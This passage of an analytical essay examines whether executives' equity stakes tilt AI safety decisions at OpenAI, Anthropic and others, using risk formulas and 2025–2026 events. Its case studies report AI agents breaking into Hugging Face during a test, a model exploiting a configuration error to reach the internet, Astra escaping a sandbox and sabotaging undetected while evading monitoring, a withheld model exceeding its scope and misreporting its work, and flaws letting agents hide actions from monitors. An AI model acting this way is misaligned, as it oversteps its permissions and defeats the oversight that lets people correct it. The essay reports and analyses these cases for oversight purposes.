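A leader may also think that refusing would achieve nothing because another company would build the same model. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman worried that "we're not going to be the only creator of this technology" and that others would leave out some of the safety limits OpenAI used. Musk gave a similar reason for entering the race, in remarks collected by Yudkowsky and Soares. He had decided that AI was coming with or without him, and said, "I'd rather be a participant." He added that AI would most likely be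 good, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

This belief removes most of the protection in the model. Let *r* be the risk of extinction if the leader stops and a rival goes ahead. The leader should now proceed when

(1 − *p*) × *u*(after) > (1 − *r*) × *u*(now),

which makes the highest acceptable risk

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *p*\*.

If the rival would create a 10% risk, a rich leader with a risk aversion of 2 would accept a total risk of up to 10.0012%. The leader would add no more than 0.0012 percentage points of risk, but would take part in a project with a one-in-ten chance of killing them. If they think their own company would be even slightly safer than the rival, they can see racing as the responsible choice.

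The formula assumes that one company's model replaces the other's. If both companies release theirs, the risks add up. Häggström illustrates this with the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI. Aaronson set his own at 2% for AI development as a whole, reasoning that advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. If every developer instead allowed a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases.

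The belief can also create the rivals it describes, and each new company gives the others another competitor to fear. According to Häggström, distrust of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and then xAI. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall founders saying they were so scared of Demis Hassabis that they had no choice but to start their own companies.

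Rivals may also be more willing to wait than a leader assumes. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of frontier models, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported him, though Huang and Amazon did not support an industry-wide slowdown. If the four leaders meant it, each had less reason to expect the others to race ahead. But public support is easy to give, and a leader who doubts the others can still use them as an excuse not to slow down.

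Equity makes this excuse more attractive by rewarding the leader for winning. But someone without equity can believe it just as strongly. Altman held almost no stake in OpenAI when he made his remark in 2023.

### Power, giving and a longer life

The model assumes money only buys comfort, which a billionaire already has. A leader who wants to pay for a Mars colony or end a disease might value the thousandth million as much as the first. If each extra dollar were worth as much to them as the last, someone consuming 1,000 times the average would accept about a 9% risk of ruin for a 10% gain, instead of 0.73% or less.

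Extinction would also destroy the project, but this is a weaker reason for caution for someone who cares about power. If only the winner of the race will have any influence, waiting may look like defeat. Selling shares would not necessarily remove this motive, because power over AI comes mostly from running the company and controlling its votes.

Musk has also predicted that AI will make goods so cheap that "Money won't matter in 2036," as Fortune (2026) reported. A leader who believed that would have little reason to risk death for a larger fortune, because the fortune would lose its value if AI went well, though control over the machines might still matter.

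A longer life is a stronger temptation than money, because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. In Jones's fuller model, with a risk aversion of 2, a society offered 10% annual growth should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29%.

The effect on one rich person is just as strong. If a successful release would lengthen their remaining life by 1%, or about five months for someone with 40 years left, they would accept nearly a 1% risk of death even with no financial gain. That is more than 700 times the risk the more cautious rich person would accept for 10% more money.

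Most people would get the medical benefits whether or not they owned shares, so this motive does not depend much on equity. A healthy leader could also wait for a safer model and still benefit from the new treatments. The temptation not to wait is greatest for someone who is old or seriously ill, since they might die during a delay of a few years.

### Which threshold judgments the ruin argument covers

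The ruin argument is most convincing for judgments about whether a model could escape human control and kill everyone. Leaders have an overwhelming personal reason to stop, whatever they own, if they take that danger seriously, expect it soon and believe stopping would prevent it. Grace pointed out in 2022 that the danger might take decades to arrive, which would weaken that reason considerably. Coxon and Hubinger expect it much sooner. A leader's beliefs about the odds of catastrophe and about rivals then matter more than the size of the stake, although the stake may influence those beliefs.

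A leader's judgment about biological weapons only sometimes puts the leader at personal risk. A pandemic could kill the leader or their family, but a smaller attack probably would not.

Most harms that safety frameworks describe, such as an attack that kills thousands of people, are too small for the argument to apply. When OpenAI decided whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, an executive who judged wrongly would almost certainly have survived the consequences.

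## What the safety decisions of 2025 and 2026 show

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. Less than a month later, while trying to raise at least $30 billion, the company withheld the next version because it was not satisfied that the model would stay within its instructions. OpenAI appears to have rushed under commercial pressure in the first case and resisted that pressure in the second. Executives made both decisions under rules that leave a lot to their judgment.

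### Where the frameworks leave room for judgment

A company often has to act before its tests settle whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this capability in its Astra model. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

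OpenAI acted on doubt, without waiting for proof. By September 1 it had the proof. OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

Anthropic has had more trouble defining its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI tools have plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. The policy's example of normal progress is ninefold growth a year in effective computing power, threefold from more computing and threefold from better methods. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth.

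If a chip shortage would have cut growth to threefold and AI tools brought it back to ninefold, the tools would have doubled the pace, but overall progress would look normal. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its policy so that such a case would not cross the threshold. It argued that the trend might well continue without speeding up, which is reasonable, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But the revision also made the threshold harder to cross, four months before Anthropic listed its shares. Crossing it would bring new duties, including outside review of any heavily redacted risk report.

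Judging whether safeguards are good enough is no easier. OpenAI's framework requires that the risks of a High or Critical model be "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI decided that Astra met this standard. Its evidence included a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters should catch many of the remaining 8.5%, but the September 1 announcement gave no figure for attempts that get past every layer. Given the same evidence, a cautious executive could have asked for another month of work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, described the framework as too vague about the level of assurance to be "much of a commitment".

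Both companies also allow themselves to relax their duties in response to a rival's conduct. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements". It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its announcements about Astra.

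Anthropic's duty to delay is narrower. It applies if Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The duty then lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic must also match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, so this duty would not apply if even one had failed to. In a close race, neither duty is likely to apply, though under the policy Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

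Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the "ultimate determination" about risk and release plans. But if the argument that rivals pose similar risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the trustees, who have no money at stake, a veto that they lack over ordinary decisions. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so one of the two executives making the decision may also determine whether the trustees get a veto.

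The executives can also propose changes to the rules. At Anthropic, the board must consult the Trust before approving a change, but it doesn't need the trustees' consent. The company issued five editions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one that let the Trust request outside reviews. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, just as it had to apply the Critical rules for the first time. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but it means a company may settle the details of a rule after learning what it would have to give up to comply.

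### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 replaced that pledge with conditional duties. Investors valued the company at $380 billion that month. Dario Amodei probably owned about 1.5% of it in May. If he held the same share in February, his stake was worth around $6 billion, and a pause that cut the valuation by 5% would have reduced its value by about $300 million.

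The company argued that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

GovAI describes another reason that bears more directly on threshold judgments. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly protections or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The company was in effect conceding that the consequences of a judgment can bias the people who make it. It responded by making the consequences of an honest judgment less severe, but the public lost the automatic pause. The incentive Anthropic described belonged to the company and would exist even if Amodei owned no shares.

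*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who pushed for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also concedes that people easily got the impression that the promise was unconditional, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on LessWrong replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was "massive", and that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original text.

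The timing of the safety decisions is weak evidence, though it looks suspicious. Anthropic received new valuations in March and September 2025 and in February and May 2026. Ten of the 15 months from March 2025 to May 2026 were within a month of one of these valuations, so a decision made in a randomly chosen month would have had a two-in-three chance of looking close to a funding round.

The same problem affects an earlier change, from May 2025. Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that could help amateurs make weapons, so it no longer had to protect those models against theft by sophisticated insiders. That month, it also offered to buy back staff shares at a $61.5 billion valuation. Its stated reason for the change was that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees able to steal one. If that was right, the extra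 security would have added little safety.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI had been strengthening Astra's safeguards since at least August 7, almost four weeks before it released the model on September 3, and had delayed parts of the model's development. It published the Critical rating on September 1, two days before the release, in the same announcement as its judgment that the safeguards were adequate.

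The short gap mattered more to outsiders. On September 1, OpenAI would not give a specific release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It published the fuller test results in a report at launch, so the public could not examine them before customers began using the model.

That evidence was mixed. OpenAI set traps in some of its hardest cyber tests to see whether a model would attack nearby security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

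OpenAI argued that this happened mainly when testers told the model to hide, and that Astra was otherwise better behaved. But OpenAI was also counting on monitoring to catch any misbehaviour. An executive could cite Astra's good behaviour as a reason to release it, or the weaker monitoring as a reason to wait.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cyber features to a small group of testers and released the rest of the model broadly. This decision gives little indication of the motive. A safety-minded executive might choose it to keep attackers away from the most dangerous tools, but so might a profit-minded one, because OpenAI could still sell Astra for ordinary work.

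Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, so his equity is a poor explanation if the company released Astra too soon. Pressure from colleagues with large stakes, investors or rivals is more plausible.

### Pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve its isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as the company's reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

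OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on October 1 with training cut off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Short pauses cost shareholders less than they might seem to. If a two-week pause delayed all of OpenAI's future profits by two weeks, and investors valued a dollar next year about 10% less than a dollar now, an $852 billion valuation would fall by about 0.4%, or $3.3 billion. Brockman would lose about $115 million, and Altman almost nothing. The losses would be much larger if customers moved to a rival and never came back.

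Pauses can also protect a company's value. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits or strict regulation, so a chief executive who cared only about the share price might have paused too. These cases are evidence that OpenAI will accept a short delay after a frightening incident, but they provide little evidence of whether it would accept a long delay without one.

### The version that OpenAI withheld

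Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on September 29 that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI was also unhappy with how the model told users about the work it had done.

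OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is the best evidence against a commercial tilt, because the company was raising money at the time. It had sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early November it had secured about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion and could raise up to $20 billion in the round, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. If withholding the model caused the whole $150 billion gap between the two valuations, it reduced the value of Brockman's stake by about $5 billion. But $1.4 trillion was only OpenAI's target, and investors may have had other doubts.

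OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Businesses don't want an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions and then describes its work badly, so the fault that made GPT-6.1 less safe also made it harder to sell. Waiting set OpenAI back less than two months. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, days before Anthropic listed, so it had a new model to offer when attention turned to its rival.

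OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the pauses and the withheld version as part of a general policy of pacing. It reports that new requirements, including a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, slow the company's releases. It also says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgments, but does not specify how often it does.

Outside evaluators have found problems that might not have appeared in OpenAI's own accounts. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

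### The postponed listing

On September 11, Altman postponed OpenAI's public listing to 2027 at the earliest, citing safety. He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Safety may not have been OpenAI's original reason for delaying its IPO. Ma notes that the New York Times had already reported in June that the company was leaning toward a delay. A top consideration was SpaceX's listing, after which its shares rose and then quickly fell. Markets were also unsettled. The summer's safety incidents could have strengthened the case for a delay that OpenAI already favoured. But Engadget's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (2026) mentions another report that the company would file as soon as September, so its plans may have changed more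 than once.

Delaying the listing may postpone most of Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but SmartAsset reports that $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence. The second condition ties a very large payment to a judgment about what an AI can do, which is a reason for outsiders to be careful if OpenAI ever announces that it has met it.

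Altman loses little by waiting because he has no block of shares to sell, while Brockman and the staff have to wait longer for an easy way to sell their stakes. Supporters of zero equity would therefore hope for this kind of decision from a leader without shares. But the decision also delays the disclosure of Altman's outside investments, which gave him a personal reason to want it.

### Delays at other companies

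Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing some of the company's riskier training environments for several weeks. Each founder held roughly $15 billion of stock at the time, which evidently did not prevent a short pause. Like OpenAI's pauses, this one probably cost the company little, and another incident just before the listing could have cost it much more.

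Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He has far more money at stake than Amodei, but Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so the delay probably had little effect on its share price. He also cited the delay to suggest that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

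Google and xAI have less of a public record to compare. Google DeepMind's model delays in 2026 may have had technical causes, and Alphabet responded by reorganising to speed up its work. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow development, but this required no sacrifice from xAI. Holding back a version of Grok while a rival released a similar model would be a much better test of that support.

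### Amodei's call to slow down

In a September 12 essay, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, he also warned that within six to 12 months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

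Ten days later Anthropic released a new version of Opus, one of its most capable models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports the release alongside a passage from the company's prospectus. In it, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. The article also reports that some analysts think no leading laboratory would slow down if that gave its rivals an advantage.

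The release shows that the essay did not bring an immediate halt, but it does not prove that Amodei was insincere. Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on the model before he published the essay, and slowing the growth of capabilities is different from stopping every release.

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will admit the evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If Anthropic alone delayed a model, its customers could switch to a rival, whereas if every leading company delayed, Anthropic would keep its place and Amodei might lose much less. A collective slowdown could help a company that was falling behind, and Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as struggling against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

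Amodei took a risk by publishing the essay. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a chief executive who cared only about the share price might have avoided telling investors that the industry should slow down. However, some customers and investors may prefer a company with a reputation for caution. Anthropic argues in its prospectus that "the market will reward" safe and reliable AI, so the essay could have been both sincere and good for business.

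### The promise on listing day

Anthropic began trading on November 19, less than ten weeks after the essay. That day, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times reports that he argued the listing would help because it put the company in a stronger financial position.

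The cash figures give that argument some support. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds before the listing at $131 billion, and the share sales added about $118 billion. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the company's computing commitments at $475 billion over the next decade. If Anthropic paid this in equal yearly amounts, its cash would last about five years. Mowshowitz's higher total of roughly $800 billion would shorten that to about three years. Either way, Anthropic could survive a delay of several months.

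Anthropic would still be paying for computers during the delay, because it cannot cancel most of these contracts. That gives the company a reason to keep selling new models even if the founders have given all their shares away.

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, sees a conflict in Anthropic's listing. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company "is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. In the filing, Anthropic warns that AI progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also acknowledges that its judgments about whether a model is safe enough may be wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

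Amodei's promise is too recent for anyone to judge it by results. It also leaves him to decide how much confidence is necessary.

### Comparing Altman and Amodei

Altman and Amodei run similar, competing companies, but only Amodei has a large stake in his. The table lists their companies' main decisions of 2026 alongside what each leader had at stake. Amodei's stakes before the listing are estimates.

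| Date in 2026 | Decision | Company's valuation | Chief executive's direct stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic drops its unconditional pause pledge | $380 billion | about $6 billion |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some frontier training | $852 billion | none |
| August | Anthropic describes pausing riskier training environments | $965 billion | about $15 billion |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra | $852 billion | none |
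| September 11 | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 | $852 billion | none |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace | $965 billion | $15 billion to $17 billion |
| Late September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | seeking about $1.4 trillion | none |
| November 19 | Anthropic lists its shares | about $1.5 trillion at the offering price | $19.7 billion |

On a simple count, the leader without equity stopped or delayed more things. Supporters of zero equity would expect this, but OpenAI also had more reason to stop, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and one of its models had reached the Critical level. A leader with a large stake might have done the same in that situation.

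Amodei's record does not fit a simple link between wealth and risk either. He had much less money at stake when Anthropic dropped its pledge in February than when he called for a slower pace in September. AI had also become more dangerous by September, which could have made him more cautious even if his growing wealth made him less so.

Neither Altman nor Amodei decides alone, and Altman's advisers may own a lot of OpenAI stock. If OpenAI and Anthropic made equally risky decisions, a chief executive's equity might not matter, or the advisers' equity might affect OpenAI's decisions as much as Amodei's affects Anthropic's.

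### How little each decision reveals

A single decision is useful evidence only if equity would have made it noticeably more or less likely. Suppose a chief executive who is swayed by equity would have dropped the pause pledge 60% of the time, and one who is not would have dropped it 50% of the time. Someone who began undecided should then put the chance that equity sways this leader at

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) = 55%.

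An act of caution with those odds reversed would bring the figure back to 50%. These percentages are invented, but most of the decisions in the table have plausible explanations on both sides, so each should shift an observer's view only slightly.

The cases are also not independent. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to OpenAI's training pause, its stricter safeguards for Astra and perhaps the postponed listing. Counting these as separate signs of restraint would give one incident too much weight.

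Most of the stated reasons come from the companies or their leaders. They have an incentive to publicise a pause, because it makes them look responsible, but no incentive to describe a meeting where someone asked for more testing and lost the argument. The public record may therefore overstate how often companies acted cautiously. It may also leave out delays that a company kept secret to avoid alarming investors.

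### Evidence that would help

The internal record of threshold judgments would be far more useful than the public announcements. It would show when test results arrived, what the safety staff recommended, and whether an executive overruled them. If executives often chose release when their advisers wanted to wait, outsiders would have good evidence of a tilt toward release. To link that tilt to equity, they would also need to know whether the executives with the largest stakes were the most likely to overrule the advice.

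Anthropic's independent evaluators could help collect this evidence by examining a model's test results and recording their verdict before hearing the company's. Suppose they agreed with the executives on clear results but would delay release for 12 of 20 unclear ones, while the executives would delay for only four. That would suggest the executives leaned toward release. The reason could still be pride or loyalty to the company, so the evaluators would have to repeat the comparison with employees who own different amounts of stock.

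Changes in an executive's wealth that are unrelated to safety would come closer to an experiment. If OpenAI's board granted Altman shares, or an Anthropic founder gave away most of a stake after the lock-up ended, researchers could compare that person's judgments on similar test results before and after. Even a clear change in one person would be limited evidence, but a similar pattern across several executives would be much stronger evidence.

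The share of computing power that a company gives to safety is easier for outsiders to follow. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. Amodei promised on listing day to direct more of the company's talent toward checking that its systems are safe. If safety's share of computing rose as Anthropic spent the money from its listing, that would be some evidence that he was keeping the promise, though safety work needs more than computing.

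The most convincing single act would be a long delay that clearly hurt the company's value. A leader with a large stake would have to hold back a model for many months while a rival sold something similar, with no recent incident and no fault that customers would notice. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks and followed incidents, and GPT-6.1 had a fault that made it a worse product.
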